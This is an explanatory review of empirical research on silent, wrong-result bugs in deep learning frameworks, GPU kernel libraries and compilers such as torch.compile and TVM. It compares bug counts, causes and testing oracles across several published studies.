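# Silent bugs in deep learning frameworks and compilers: what the empirical studies show

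## Silent bugs and the software they occur in

In deep learning, a program learns a task by adjusting the weights of a neural network, which are millions or billions of numbers. Almost everyone defines, trains and runs these networks with a framework, a library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, instead of writing the arithmetic by hand. The framework relies on compilers, small GPU programs and mathematical libraries. All of this software has bugs, as any other software does. Many of these bugs stop the program or print an error. When a bug is silent, the program runs to the end and behaves wrongly without printing an error.

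*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) introduces the subject with the case of a TensorFlow user who trained a tiny model to 100% accuracy and saved it. When the user immediately reloaded the model, its accuracy measured 50%, and TensorFlow printed no warning.

### One training step, from the top down

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The program feeds the network a batch of examples, measures how far off its answers are (the loss), works out how each weight contributed to the error, and changes the weights slightly. The step passes through several layers of software before it reaches the chip, and any of them can return a wrong but plausible number.

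The user program is at the top of the software stack. It is usually a Python script that specifies the network's layers, the loss and the data. It does little arithmetic itself and calls the framework's interface for the rest. *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2022) divides a framework into five levels: the user interface, the computational graph, the operations, general utilities such as type conversion, and code for particular hardware and operating systems.

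Keras, the interface of TensorFlow, once miscalculated the loss over a dataset by taking the plain mean of the batch losses, even when the batches differed in size. Tambon and colleagues describe a case with three examples and a batch size of two. The first batch holds two examples with a mean loss of 10, and the second holds one example with a loss of 9. Keras reported (10 + 9) / 2 = 9.5, but weighting each batch by its size gives (10 × 2 + 9 × 1) / 3, or about 9.67. Training was unaffected because Keras did not use the reported loss to compute its updates.

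Below the interface, the framework represents the computation as a graph. The nodes are operations, such as multiplication, and the edges carry tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Frameworks rewrite this graph for speed, for example by fusing neighbouring operations or computing a repeated expression only once. A faulty rewrite can produce a graph that runs without an error but computes a different function from the original.

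Training also needs gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Frameworks compute them by automatic differentiation. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the framework records each operation as it runs, then works backward through the record from the result to the inputs, applying the chain rule. Each operation therefore needs a rule for its gradient as well as code for its output, and the rule can be wrong even when the output is right. The loss may still fall, because a partly wrong gradient often points in roughly the right direction.

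A deep learning compiler can then turn the model into optimized code for particular hardware. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the three stages of torch.compile, PyTorch's own compiler. First, TorchDynamo analyses the Python program as it runs and extracts a graph. TorchInductor then translates the graph into code for a CPU or GPU, and a conventional compiler or the GPU compiler Triton turns that into machine code. If the first stage doesn't check fully for changes in the model's state, it can reuse a stored graph that is out of date. Errors can also occur when an operation overwrites a tensor in place while a second name still refers to the same memory. If the compiler fails to track that shared memory, a later operation reads the wrong values. Faults like these, which make the compiled model compute something different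 from the source model, are called miscompilations.

The arithmetic happens in kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a GPU. A library may hold many kernels for the same operation. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) traces a call for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. The library checks the inputs, looks up a kernel by data type, dimensions and GPU architecture, compiles a special version if none is ready, and launches the kernel. If the check admits an input that the kernel cannot handle, or the lookup returns the wrong kernel, the GPU may still return a tensor with the right shape but wrong values. Because the choice of kernel depends on the dimensions and the architecture, a bug may occur only for one tensor size on one generation of GPU.

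Chip makers supply many kernels. The release notes for NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 2* disclose two faults that could produce incorrect results. In cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, a multiplication could ignore the scale factor of tensors in NVFP4, a four-bit number format whose stored values must be multiplied by that factor to give the actual values. The other fault had been in the compiler for GPU code since version 12.8. When threads in a kernel took different branches and failed to rejoin, the kernel could continue with stale or corrupted values.

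Large models need many GPUs, and a distributed library such as Megatron-LM splits the work among them. Each GPU computes its share, then the GPUs exchange and combine results. *TTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for checking such training, lists bugs in which an operation received outdated or wrongly scaled inputs, and others in which GPUs communicated in the wrong groups or the wrong order.

Finally, the framework's optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights, and any error in the gradients becomes part of the model. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *OpGuard*, from experience with training at the technology company ByteDance, that such faults often start in a few tensor elements or on a single device and spread as the machines synchronize. By the time engineers see an odd loss curve, the cause is many operations back.

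### One prediction

A prediction goes down through the same layers but needs no gradients or optimizer. It also requires loading the saved weights, the step where the TensorFlow user above lost half the accuracy. A serving engine such as vLLM then groups requests from many users into batches.

Inference also gives people less to monitor than training, where engineers can follow the loss curve. A chatbot user sees only the answer. *Ekka* (2026) classifies 70 reports of silent errors in vLLM and a similar engine, SGLang. The most common symptom, in about 44% of the reports, was normal-looking text from a model whose benchmark scores had dropped.

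### What counts as a silent bug

Tambon and colleagues included a report in their study if the framework's developers had acknowledged a real bug, somebody could reproduce it, the program did not crash, hang or fail, and a fix eventually followed. Only the third condition concerns silence. The others keep doubtful cases out of the sample, though a bug that nobody has yet acknowledged or fixed is still a bug.

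This criterion also covers bugs that don't produce wrong numbers. In one of their cases, a progress bar printed hundreds of thousands of equals signs. In another, repeated evaluations ran about 25 times slower than in the previous major version. The term wrong-result bug is narrower and covers only silent bugs that produce an incorrect computed value, such as the 9.5 above.

### Rounding, and why "wrong" needs a tolerance

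Computers hold most of a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight binary digits, a little over two decimal ones. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only the even numbers. Add 1 to 256 and the exact answer, 257, lies halfway between two representable values; the usual rule for ties gives 256. Hence:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

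256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Two programs that add in these two orders get results that differ by 0.8%, yet both are correct in the sense that they round every step as the format prescribes. If the ones are added one at a time, the total stays at 256, however many there are. Kernels usually avoid the worst of these errors by keeping running totals in 32 bits, although PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns that some GPUs reduce a few intermediate totals to lower precision for speed. It also states that PyTorch does not guarantee identical bits for mathematically identical computations.

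Large numerical differences can occur without a bug. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, includes a short script that multiplies a matrix of 2,048 rows by another matrix, then computes the first row of the result again on its own. The two versions of that row differ by as much as 1,669. With the numbers in that script, partial sums can reach around a billion before they cancel, so a tiny relative error in them can be a large absolute error.

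A test must therefore allow some difference. PyTorch's standard comparison function accepts a value if

|actual − expected| ≤ atol + rtol × |expected|

where atol is a fixed allowance and rtol a relative one. By default PyTorch sets rtol to 0.016 for bfloat16 and 0.0000013 for 32-bit numbers, with an atol of 0.00001 for both. For an expected value of 258 in bfloat16 the allowance comes to just over 4, so 256 passes. The blogger drisspg (2025) tried to derive these defaults from rounding error and could not. The bfloat16 figure is about four times the largest relative error from rounding a single number, the 32-bit figure about 22 times, and the 64-bit figure some 900 million times.

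A tolerance wide enough for rounding also lets real bugs through. Suppose the second batch in the Keras example had a loss of 9.5 instead of 9. The faulty average would then be 9.75 instead of 9.83, and a bfloat16 test with the default settings would miss the error. Tightening the tolerance brings back the false alarms. Zhou and colleagues add that a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a model's raw output scores but a sign of a serious bug in the loss.

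Rounding can also cause problems for users when the code has no fault. *Ekka* attributes about 19% of the serving problems to numerical precision rather than a logical defect. By the definition used here, these are not silent bugs unless the tool was less accurate than promised, but they look the same as silent bugs in the issue tracker.

### Nondeterminism, user mistakes and faulty hardware

Different random seeds can make the same program give different results in two runs on the same input. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) lists other causes. NVIDIA's cuDNN library can time several convolution algorithms and use the fastest, which may differ from run to run. Some kernels use atomic additions, in which GPU cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. For predictions, Thinking Machines found that the main cause is changing batch size. The same batch gives the same output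 every time, but the kernels add in a different order for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server.

Except for the differences caused by seeds, these differences also come from rounding, and each of the results is acceptable. But real bugs can also make results vary between runs. If two threads race to write to the same memory, some outcomes are right and others are wrong. Variation alone doesn't show whether there is a bug, so Zhou and colleagues first fix the seeds, the data order and the choice of kernels, then treat any remaining variation as a possible bug.

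Mistakes in the user's own program produce the same symptoms. *torchtest2* (2026) collects examples such as a running loss that is never reset, inputs and labels that are shuffled separately, and a training loop that doesn't clear old gradients. In these cases the framework works as documented. It is not always clear, though, whether the user or the framework is at fault. In one of Tambon and colleagues' cases, a user gave the optimizer a variable as its learning rate and later set that variable to zero, which should have frozen the model, but the trained value kept changing. The researchers concede that the user could be blamed for departing from good practice, but they counted the case as a bug because Keras accepted the variable without a warning and its documentation did not forbid it.

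Hardware can also cause silent errors. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studies machines that compute wrong values without any failure signal. It cites Meta, which attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to such corruption, and Google, which estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Some authors also use the term "silent data corruption" for software bugs.

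*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that engineers tend to suspect the code first and can lose weeks looking for a bug in it. Engineers can tell a software bug from a hardware fault by replaying the same step on the same data on a healthy machine, with the sources of nondeterminism fixed. The error recurs there if the cause is a software bug, but not if it is a hardware fault. The healthy machine should have the same type of GPU, because some software bugs appear on only one type. Many replays may be needed, because the defective GPUs repeated their errors at rates ranging from every replay to one in 100 million.

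### Oracles and differential testing

A test's oracle is whatever it uses to decide whether an output is right. For a small sum, the oracle is the known answer. Nobody knows in advance what a network with billions of weights should output, so testers mostly use differential testing, in which they run the same computation in two ways and treat a disagreement beyond a set tolerance as a possible bug. They might compare a CPU with a GPU, compiled code with uncompiled code, one GPU with many, or an earlier release with the current one.

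The method has two limitations that adjusting the tolerance cannot fix. It does not show which side is wrong when the two disagree, and it misses a bug when both sides call the same faulty kernel, because their results will agree. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that no universal oracle can reliably catch every silent bug because the bugs take different forms; a wrong gradient needs a different check than a wrong output.

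Zhou and colleagues avoid the need for a tolerance by arranging two training runs so that every compared tensor should match bit for bit. The first mismatch then shows where to look for the bug. This works only where engineers can make both runs add numbers in the same order.

### Safety arguments and the evidence about bugs

A safety argument is a structured case, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of that evidence comes from running the model, such as test scores, measured error rates and trials under difficult conditions. These results apply to the deployed system only if it computes what the tested one did. If a compiler or a new library version silently alters the model after testing, the results are for a different model from the one in use.

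Evidence about how often silent bugs occur comes from four kinds of record. Public trackers hold issues, in which users report problems, and pull requests, in which developers propose code changes. Both depend on somebody noticing the bug. Incident reports describe one failure in a real training run or service, usually in detail, but companies choose which reports to publish. Release histories can show when a bug was introduced and fixed. For example, NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Patches* identifies the release that introduced a matrix multiplication error on Hopper GPUs and the patch that removed it. Automated testing looks for bugs that no user has reported. A testing tool from *Grounding Deep Learning Framework Testing in Data Flow* (2026) led to 55 new reports of crashes and silent errors in the frameworks PyTorch and MindSpore, of which developers confirmed 41.

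## Bug reports from TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch and other frameworks

Most figures on framework bugs come from researchers who read old bug reports and fixes and classify them by hand. Chen and colleagues did this for 1,000 bugs, 250 each from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and DL4J (a Java framework). They searched the projects' repositories for merged pull requests with words like "fix", "defect" or "error" in the title or tags, and read 1,250 of them to find the 1,000 bugs. PyTorch had the fewest such pull requests, so they read all the matching ones from June 2018 to October 2021 and found 250 bugs. For each of the other projects, they worked backward from October 2021 until they had 250 bugs, reaching only August 2020 for TensorFlow.

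Two researchers labelled each bug independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), was about 0.35 on the first 5% of the sample. It rose to 0.8 after a training session and later stayed above 0.95.

Just over half of the bugs, 514, crashed the program. Another 188 kept the framework from compiling or installing, 21 made it slow or made it waste memory, and 3 made it hang. The researchers could not determine the symptom of 31 bugs. The remaining 243, or 24.3%, caused "incorrect functionality", in which the framework behaved wrongly but did not crash. TensorFlow had 43 of these, PyTorch 79, MXNet 56 and DL4J 65.

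In 115 of the 243 cases, the framework produced a wrong intermediate state, such as the output of a single operation. In 105 the model's predictions were wrong, and in 23 the model had the wrong structure. Wrong intermediate states account for 46 of PyTorch's 79 cases. Chen and colleagues traced most of those 46 to work on the code that exports PyTorch models to ONNX, an exchange format for neural networks. PyTorch's count may therefore be higher than the other frameworks' because of heavy development in that one component.

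### Why incorrect functionality is broader than a wrong result

Some of the 243 bugs did not produce a wrong number, and a few were not silent. Faulty error handling caused 23 of the 243. In 13 of those, the framework printed an error message with the wrong text, and in one it raised an error when nothing was wrong. In the other nine, it didn't raise an error when it should have, so it may have continued and computed something meaningless.

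Excluding the 23 bugs in model structure leaves 220. Excluding the 14 wrong or needless error messages as well leaves at least 206, since the two groups may overlap. With this rough correction, wrong-result bugs make up about a fifth of the thousand. The correction removes slightly too many, because a model with the wrong structure will often compute wrong numbers too.

The share also depends on what else is in the sample. Build failures make up almost a fifth of the sample, and they matter little to someone who already has a working framework installed. Excluding them and the 31 unclear cases raises the share of incorrect functionality from 24% to 31%.

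In *An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Du, Sui and colleagues (2022) read 3,555 reports from TensorFlow, MXNet and Baidu's framework PaddlePaddle, and found 1,552 actual bugs. Their "wrong output" category is much closer to wrong-result bugs, covering cases where the program computes a wrong result and presents it to the user. For instance, TensorFlow returned wrong values when decoding 16-bit PNG images, and PaddlePaddle gave incorrect predictions when running on several GPUs.

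Du and colleagues allowed only one effect per bug and ranked the effects by severity: crash, hang, failed operation, wrong output, warning. If a bug corrupted results for one user and crashed the program for another, they recorded a crash. Their wrong-output category is therefore too narrow because it misses bugs that also had a more severe effect, whereas Chen and colleagues' category is too broad. Du and colleagues classified more than half of their bugs as crashes.

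### How the samples compare

Jia, Zhong and colleagues sorted framework bugs this way before Chen and colleagues did. For *The Symptoms, Causes, and Repairs of bugs inside a Deep Learning Library* (2021), they started with 2,067 TensorFlow pull requests from December 2017 to March 2019 and kept 202 bug fixes. They defined six symptoms, including the "functional error", in which a program does not work as designed. In *An Empirical Study on Bugs Inside PyTorch* (2023), Ho, Majdinasab and colleagues applied the same categories to PyTorch to compare the two frameworks directly.

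Unusually, the PyTorch study selected bugs by the number of emoji reactions from users. Of 19,373 closed issues, it kept the 2,205 that a developer had triaged and that had a linked pull request. It then took the 200 bug reports with the most reactions and later dropped six that were not bugs. Crashes made up 35% of the remaining 194 and functional errors 32%. These were also the two most common symptoms in TensorFlow, but build failures accounted for 23% of bugs in TensorFlow and 11% in PyTorch.

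Incorrect functionality accounts for 31.6% of Chen and colleagues' PyTorch sample and 32% of Ho and colleagues'. One team read every bug fix it could find from more than three years, while the other picked the issues that users reacted to most. The close match is probably partly luck, since the two sets of categories differ; Ho and colleagues, for example, count unwanted warnings separately. Some of their functional errors clearly produced wrong results, such as a bug that made BatchNorm, a layer that rescales the values passing through a network, give incorrect output.

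Tambon and colleagues looked only for silent bugs. Three researchers voted on each of the 1,168 closed issues tagged both "bug" and "keras" in TensorFlow's tracker. All three thought 57 of them qualified. They disagreed about another 79, of which 38 got two votes and 41 got one. After discussion they accepted 26 of the issues with two votes and none of those with one. They then removed three duplicates, two user mistakes and an issue that had closed without a resolution, which left 77 bugs.

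The 77 silent bugs make up 6.6% of the Keras issues, compared with the 17.2% that Chen and colleagues found for TensorFlow. Most of the gap is probably because the Keras percentage is based on all issues with the bug tag, which developers also put on many things that are not bugs. Du and colleagues found an actual bug in only 41.7% of the TensorFlow reports with that tag. If the same rate held for Keras, the 1,168 issues would contain about 487 actual bugs, and 77 would be 16% of them. This estimate is rough because Du and colleagues' reports cover all of TensorFlow and end in 2019.

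Users' own programs have silent bugs as well. Hong, Sun and colleagues collected 14,523 PyTorch forum posts for *Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs*, filtered them with a chatbot and then by hand, and found 365 such bugs. About 81% caused abnormal output, such as a loss that never fell or a model that predicted the same class for every input. A typical mistake is to apply softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, before a loss function that already includes it.

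| Study | What the researchers counted | Category | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 fixed bugs in four frameworks | Incorrect functionality | 243 | 24.3% |
| | 250 in TensorFlow | Incorrect functionality | 43 | 17.2% |
| | 250 in PyTorch | Incorrect functionality | 79 | 31.6% |
| | 250 in MXNet | Incorrect functionality | 56 | 22.4% |
| | 250 in DL4J | Incorrect functionality | 65 | 26.0% |
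| Ho and colleagues | 194 fixed bugs in PyTorch | Functional error | 62 | 32.0% |
| Tambon and colleagues | 1,168 closed Keras issues, including non-bugs | Reproducible silent bug | 77 | 6.6% |
| | The 77 silent bugs | Wrong calculation | 23 | 29.9% |
| Hong and colleagues | 365 silent bugs in users' programs | Abnormal output | 295 | 80.8% |

Only the rows for incorrect functionality and functional errors are roughly comparable, and they range from 17% to 32%. These figures cover bugs that somebody noticed and fixed, so they can't be used to estimate the share of all framework bugs that are silent. They are also getting old. Chen and colleagues' sample ends in October 2021 and Ho and colleagues' in October 2022, both before the release of torch.compile. Figures for compilers come from separate studies.

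### Causes

The most common causes in Chen and colleagues' sample are incorrectly implemented algorithms (152 bugs), data type mistakes (142), bad configuration files (134), mismatched tensor shapes (122) and misused programming interfaces (118). This ranking includes bugs with any symptom. Configuration mistakes usually stop the framework from building, and only 3 of the 134 led to incorrect functionality.

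Arithmetic mistakes, such as a wrong operator or an overflow, are much rarer, with 34 bugs, but 21 of them led to incorrect functionality. They are the only cause that led to incorrect functionality more often than to a crash. One of the 34 was in MXNet code that selects part of a tensor. A negative index there counts from the end, so in a dimension of length 10 the index −3 means position 10 + (−3) = 7. The code subtracted the index instead of adding it, which gave 10 − (−3) = 13.

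Du and colleagues list another MXNet case, in a function that computes the norm of an array (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For arrays in the 16-bit format float16, MXNet also kept the sum in float16, where the largest number is 65,504. A single entry of 256, whose square is 65,536, therefore pushes the sum out of range, even though the norm itself would fit easily.

Wrong or missing assignments also tend to be silent, with 22 of 53 leading to incorrect functionality. Shape mistakes did the same in 39 of 122 cases, even though one would expect a tensor of the wrong shape to cause an error at the next operation. In one PyTorch bug, a convolution added its padding along the wrong dimensions, and the later operations used the wrong values. Jia and colleagues had already found a link between mismatched dimensions and functional errors in TensorFlow.

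Tambon and colleagues could examine the causes of only 29 of their 77 silent bugs, because most of the other issues did not identify the change that fixed them. Using Jia and colleagues' list of causes, they classified 48% of the 29 as "processing" errors, which are mainly variables with a wrong initial value or a wrong assignment. Jia and colleagues had found that 22% of TensorFlow bugs of all kinds were processing errors.

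Research teams don't apply those labels very consistently, though. Ho and colleagues, working from the same list, attributed just 2% of PyTorch bugs to processing and 26% to logic errors, while Jia and colleagues attributed 10% of TensorFlow bugs to logic errors. The two frameworks probably don't differ that much, and the teams may well have classified similar bugs differently. Combining processing, logic and algorithm errors removes most of this problem. Together they account for 35% of TensorFlow bugs and 40% of PyTorch bugs, but 76% of the silent Keras bugs. Silent bugs seem to come mostly from ordinary mistakes in program logic that leave the code able to run.

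None of the 29 was a "corner case", a rare situation that the code handles wrongly. Tambon and colleagues suggest that corner cases usually cause a visible failure, but this is doubtful as a general rule. Ho and colleagues report one in which PyTorch lost gradients when a program called automatic differentiation inside a function on several GPUs.

### Locations

Chen and colleagues assigned 845 of their bugs to one of the five levels of a framework. Most of the rest were in configuration files, which belong to no level. The code for individual operations had the most bugs, 260, or 31%. The user interface had 193, the graph level 175, general utilities 158, and the code for particular hardware and operating systems 59. Almost half of the graph-level bugs, 82, were in code that rewrites graphs for speed or converts them to another format.

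These counts do not show that code for operations is more prone to bugs than other code, because there is a great deal of it and Chen and colleagues do not report bugs per line. They also do not break down the bugs at each level by symptom, so the 260 bugs include crashes as well as wrong results.

Other studies divide the frameworks differently. Jia and colleagues, who grouped bugs by TensorFlow's directories, found 26% in its programming interfaces and 12% in its kernels. Ho and colleagues classified 41% of PyTorch's bugs as belonging to its core, a large category that includes the basic tensor operations. Of the 77 silent Keras bugs, 19 were in the "engine", 14 in the layers and 13 in the functions for building and running models. The engine is an internal module containing the basic classes that the other modules build on. Users are not supposed to call it directly, so the symptoms of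 a fault there tend to appear elsewhere.

*Understanding Bugs in Multi-Language Deep Learning Frameworks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sorted 1,497 bugs from MXNet, PyTorch and TensorFlow by subject. In PyTorch, 31% of the fixes changed source files in more than one language, nearly always Python and C++. The share was 43% for bugs in algorithm design, which includes loss functions and gradients, 54% for data bugs, which include tensor arithmetic and indexing, and only 5% for build problems. The categories do not separate wrong results from crashes, so the paper gives no share of wrong-result bugs to compare with the other studies.

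The parts of PyTorch that produce numbers are also the parts where a fix most often involves two languages, so a developer who reads only the Python code may miss the fault. The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers identified languages from the files in each pull request. A C++ fix that came with a new Python test would apparently count as involving two languages. Jia and colleagues found that only 5% of TensorFlow bugs involved several languages, compared with 16% in the later study.

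### What silent bugs did to Keras users

Tambon and colleagues sorted their 77 bugs into seven groups by effect on the user's program. They later asked 103 developers whether they had ever encountered a bug of each kind.

| Effect | Bugs among the 77 | Developers who had met one |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 23 (29.9%) | 45% |
| Wrong parameter setting | 16 (20.8%) | 48% |
| Wrong displayed message | 15 (19.5%) | 34% |
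| Wrong save or reload | 10 (13.0%) | 47% |
| Wrong shape of a result | 6 (7.8%) | 51% |
| Slowdown or excess memory use | 4 (5.2%) | 55% |
| Wrong model structure | 3 (3.9%) | 28% |

At most 58 of the 77 silent bugs produced wrong results, since the other 19 involved displayed messages or slowdowns. Some of the 58 are doubtful because they concern shape and structure. In one of these, Keras reported a layer's output shape as (None, (2,)) instead of (None, 2), but the layer itself worked normally. Wrong calculations and wrong saves account for 33 bugs, so between 43% and 75% of the silent bugs produced wrong results.

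The researchers also rated each bug's impact from 1 to 4. Level 1 bugs affect only the display. Level 2 bugs give the user false information about the model, and level 3 bugs change how the model operates, with little effect on its output. Level 4 bugs make the model's results completely different from what they should be. Thirteen of the 23 wrong calculations and six of the ten bugs in saving were rated level 4, while 13 of the 15 wrong messages were rated level 1.

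The faulty averaging of batch losses, which gave 9.5 instead of 9.67, is a wrong calculation at level 2, because Keras did not train on the reported number. It is also a good example of how an error can stay out of sight. Suppose that n examples form k batches, and that the last batch has only r examples. Then:

reported loss − correct loss = (1/k − r/n) × (loss of the last batch − mean loss of the others)

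The user who reported the bug demonstrated it with three examples. With a batch size of two, the error is (1/2 − 1/3) × (9 − 10), or about −0.17. With a batch size of one or three, all batches are the same size and the error is zero. A test set of 10,000 examples with a batch size of 32 has 313 batches, the last with 16 examples, so the first factor shrinks to 0.0016. If the loss of the last batch is a full point higher than that of the others, the reported figure is off by less than 0.002. Few people would notice an error that small in a real project.

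The save-and-reload bug is harder to classify. The user trained a model with two output units on four points, two from each class, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 50% on reloading. Tambon and colleagues attribute this to changed weights and put the bug at level 4. But the program also printed the loss, which was zero both before saving and after reloading. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so it is zero only if that probability is 1. A model with zero loss on all four points should therefore have an accuracy of 100%.

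Unless the loss was also wrong, a better explanation for the printed numbers is that the weights survived and Keras miscalculated the accuracy after reloading. In that case the model still worked, and the bug belongs at level 2. If a bug in a model with two output units is this easy to misjudge, some of the other ratings may also be wrong, even though the two raters agreed fairly well (a weighted kappa of 0.76).

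For the survey, Tambon and colleagues emailed 4,187 addresses of TensorFlow users and posted the questionnaire on two Reddit forums. They received 103 answers, a response rate of under 3%, and people who had suffered from silent bugs were probably more likely to reply. Of the respondents, 73% considered silent bugs more problematic than bugs that crash or hang, and 76% found the study's impact scale relevant. Saving and reloading problems worried them most, with 54% giving these the highest severity rating. Some respondents wanted to merge levels 3 and 4 of the impact scale. One argued that a bad learning rate, which the study placed at level 3, should be at level 4 because it can make training unstable.

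The bugs that surveyed developers had met most often differ from those most common in the issue tracker sample. Slowdowns rank first in the survey but second to last in the sample, while wrong calculations rank first in the sample but fifth in the survey. Tambon and colleagues think that the framework's developers fix the serious kinds sooner, so fewer users run into them. A simpler possible explanation is that people can report only the bugs they noticed. A program that takes ten times as long as before is hard to overlook, while a wrong calculation may leave no trace a user would recognize. One respondent wrote about wrong parameter settings: "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway".

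## Bug reports from deep learning compilers

Without a compiler, a framework runs a model one operation at a time, in the order the program calls them. A deep learning compiler works on many operations together, so it can merge, reorder or remove them. This makes models faster, but it can produce wrong results even when every individual operation in the framework is correct.

### How compilation can change a result

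Compilation has roughly four steps. The compiler captures the model as a graph, optimizes the graph, lowers each operation to simpler ones, and generates code for the chip. The output of each step should be equivalent to its input.

Graph capture is easy when the user has already defined the whole graph, as with older compilers such as TVM. torch.compile must derive the graph from a Python program as it runs, and Python programs can redefine almost anything. Li and colleagues describe a model that computes x + x in a PyTorch mode that replaces every addition with a multiplication. For x = 3, the uncompiled program returned 9, but the compiled program returned 6 because torch.compile had recorded an ordinary addition.

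During graph optimization, the compiler rewrites the graph using rules that should preserve its meaning. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) shows a short program that applies softmax, adds up the probabilities and rounds the total down to a whole number. The compiler replaced the total with the constant 1.0 because probabilities add up to 1. But in floating point the total often comes out slightly lower, and rounding 0.9999999 down gives 0. The compiled program's answer is closer to the exact mathematical result, but this is still a miscompilation because it differs from what the source program computes.

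Lowering breaks a complex operation into simpler ones. In one bug, torch.compile incorrectly lowered diag_embed, an operation that places the entries of a vector on the diagonal of a matrix. The bug occurred when a caller gave one of the operation's dimensions as a negative number, which counts from the end.

When generating code, the compiler also has to work out where each number is in memory. One torch.compile bug involved a table of three index pairs stored column by column, with the first column at positions 0 to 2 and the second at positions 3 to 5. The generated C++ code started reading the second column at position 1.

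### TVM, Glow and nGraph

Shen, Ma and colleagues (2021), who published their data as *DLCstudy*, examined three compilers: Apache's TVM, Facebook's Glow and Intel's nGraph. They collected 1,361 bug-fixing pull requests merged over 15 months and identified 603 bugs: 318 in TVM, 145 in Glow and 140 in nGraph. Nearly 20% of the bugs involved types, especially tensor types, as when a compiler treats integers as floating-point numbers.

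Compilers hold a model in an intermediate representation, or IR, between steps. A high-level IR describes the graph of operations, and a low-level IR describes loops and memory accesses. The stage that optimizes the high-level IR had the most bugs. *Fuzzing Deep Learning Compilers with HirGen* (2022), which shares several authors with the 603-bug study, reports this stage's share as 44.92%.

About a quarter of these compiler bugs caused wrong output. Li and colleagues report 151 of 575 (26.3%), but the dataset has 603 bugs, which would make the share 25.0%. They do not explain the smaller denominator, though the missing 28 may be bugs without a clear symptom.

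Du, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Common Bugs in Deep Learning Compilers*, found a much lower share. They read 2,717 closed reports from the three compilers above and two others, PlaidML from Intel and Tensor Comprehensions from Facebook. Most were questions, feature requests, duplicates or reports with too little information, although Du and colleagues describe all of them as bugs in the abstract.

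| Compiler | Closed reports | Actual bugs among the reports | Wrong output among the bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVM | 1,578 | 25.0% | 11.4% |
| Glow | 496 | 24.2% | 15.8% |
| nGraph | 239 | 28.5% | 7.4% |
| PlaidML | 290 | 17.6% | 5.6% |
| Tensor Comprehensions | 114 | 31.6% | 19.4% |

These percentages correspond to about 670 actual bugs, of which about 79, or 12%, produced wrong output. The high figure for Tensor Comprehensions comes from only seven bugs. Du and colleagues also counted misleading log messages and graphs that the compiler failed to optimize as wrong output, so some of the 79 are not wrong-result bugs.

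The two studies differ even on TVM, Glow and nGraph alone, where Du and colleagues' share is still about 12%. One likely reason is that Du and colleagues started from bug reports, which users have an obvious reason to file after a crash, while Shen and colleagues started from fixes, which include faults that developers found in their own code before anyone complained. The studies also use different labels, so the real gap may be smaller than it looks.

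The survey *Deep Learning Library Testing* (2024) summarizes the early compiler studies as finding that crashes and wrong code are the most common kinds of bug. This summary doesn't fit Du and colleagues' results for nGraph, where 29.4% of the bugs were build or compilation errors and only 7.4% caused wrong output.

Du and colleagues classified 485 of the bugs as "semantic", meaning that the code did not do what its programmer intended. A typical example is a function that omits a case it should handle. Of these bugs, 14.2% caused wrong output, compared with 11.1% of faults in the surrounding software and 6.7% of compatibility problems. Memory bugs caused only crashes and warnings.

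The paper's table of correlations contradicts this by linking wrong output to memory bugs rather than semantic ones. The table probably contains a copying error, because four of the five figures in the row for wrong output repeat the row above. The percentages in the text are more reliable, and they agree with the finding from Keras that silent bugs come mostly from ordinary mistakes in program logic.

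### The 116 wrong-output bugs in torch.compile

Li and colleagues began with the 296 issues that PyTorch's developers had labelled high priority between April 2024 and April 2025. Of these, 138 concerned torch.compile, more than any other component. Fifty-seven of the torch.compile issues (41.3%) were about wrong output from a compiled model, almost as many as were about crashes.

To study such bugs in detail, they searched closed PyTorch issues from April 2023 to April 2025 for "torch.compile" and found 2,542 candidates. They removed 581 feature and help requests, 379 issues that were not about compiler bugs, and 1,329 with other symptoms, such as crashes or memory leaks. From the remaining 253 reports of wrong output, they removed 93 that developers had not confirmed, 34 duplicates, and 10 with no clear root cause, which left 116 bugs.

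| Type | Subcategory | Bugs | Root causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph (23) | Capturing the program's meaning | 18 | Incomplete tracing of custom code (9), overly aggressive optimization (5), no fallback for unsupported functions (4) |
| | Reusing cached graphs | 5 | Missing or incorrect conditions for reuse |
| Operator (44) | Transforming operations | 21 | Mismatch in meaning (13), aggressive optimization or numerical instability (6), incompatibility with hardware or other software (2) |
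| | Generating low-level code | 23 | Numerical instability or mismatched precision (13), unhandled boundary cases (7), incompatibility with the target language (3) |
| Memory (39) | Handling in-place operations | 25 | Incorrect tracking of shared memory (17), incorrect optimization of in-place operations (8) |
| | Memory layout conflicts | 14 | Missing compatibility checks (8), incorrect tracking of the layout (6) |
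| Other (10) | Configuration | 5 | Unsuitable settings for other compilers |
| | Precision | 3 | For example, conversion to a less precise data type |
| | External libraries | 2 | Faults in the Triton compiler |

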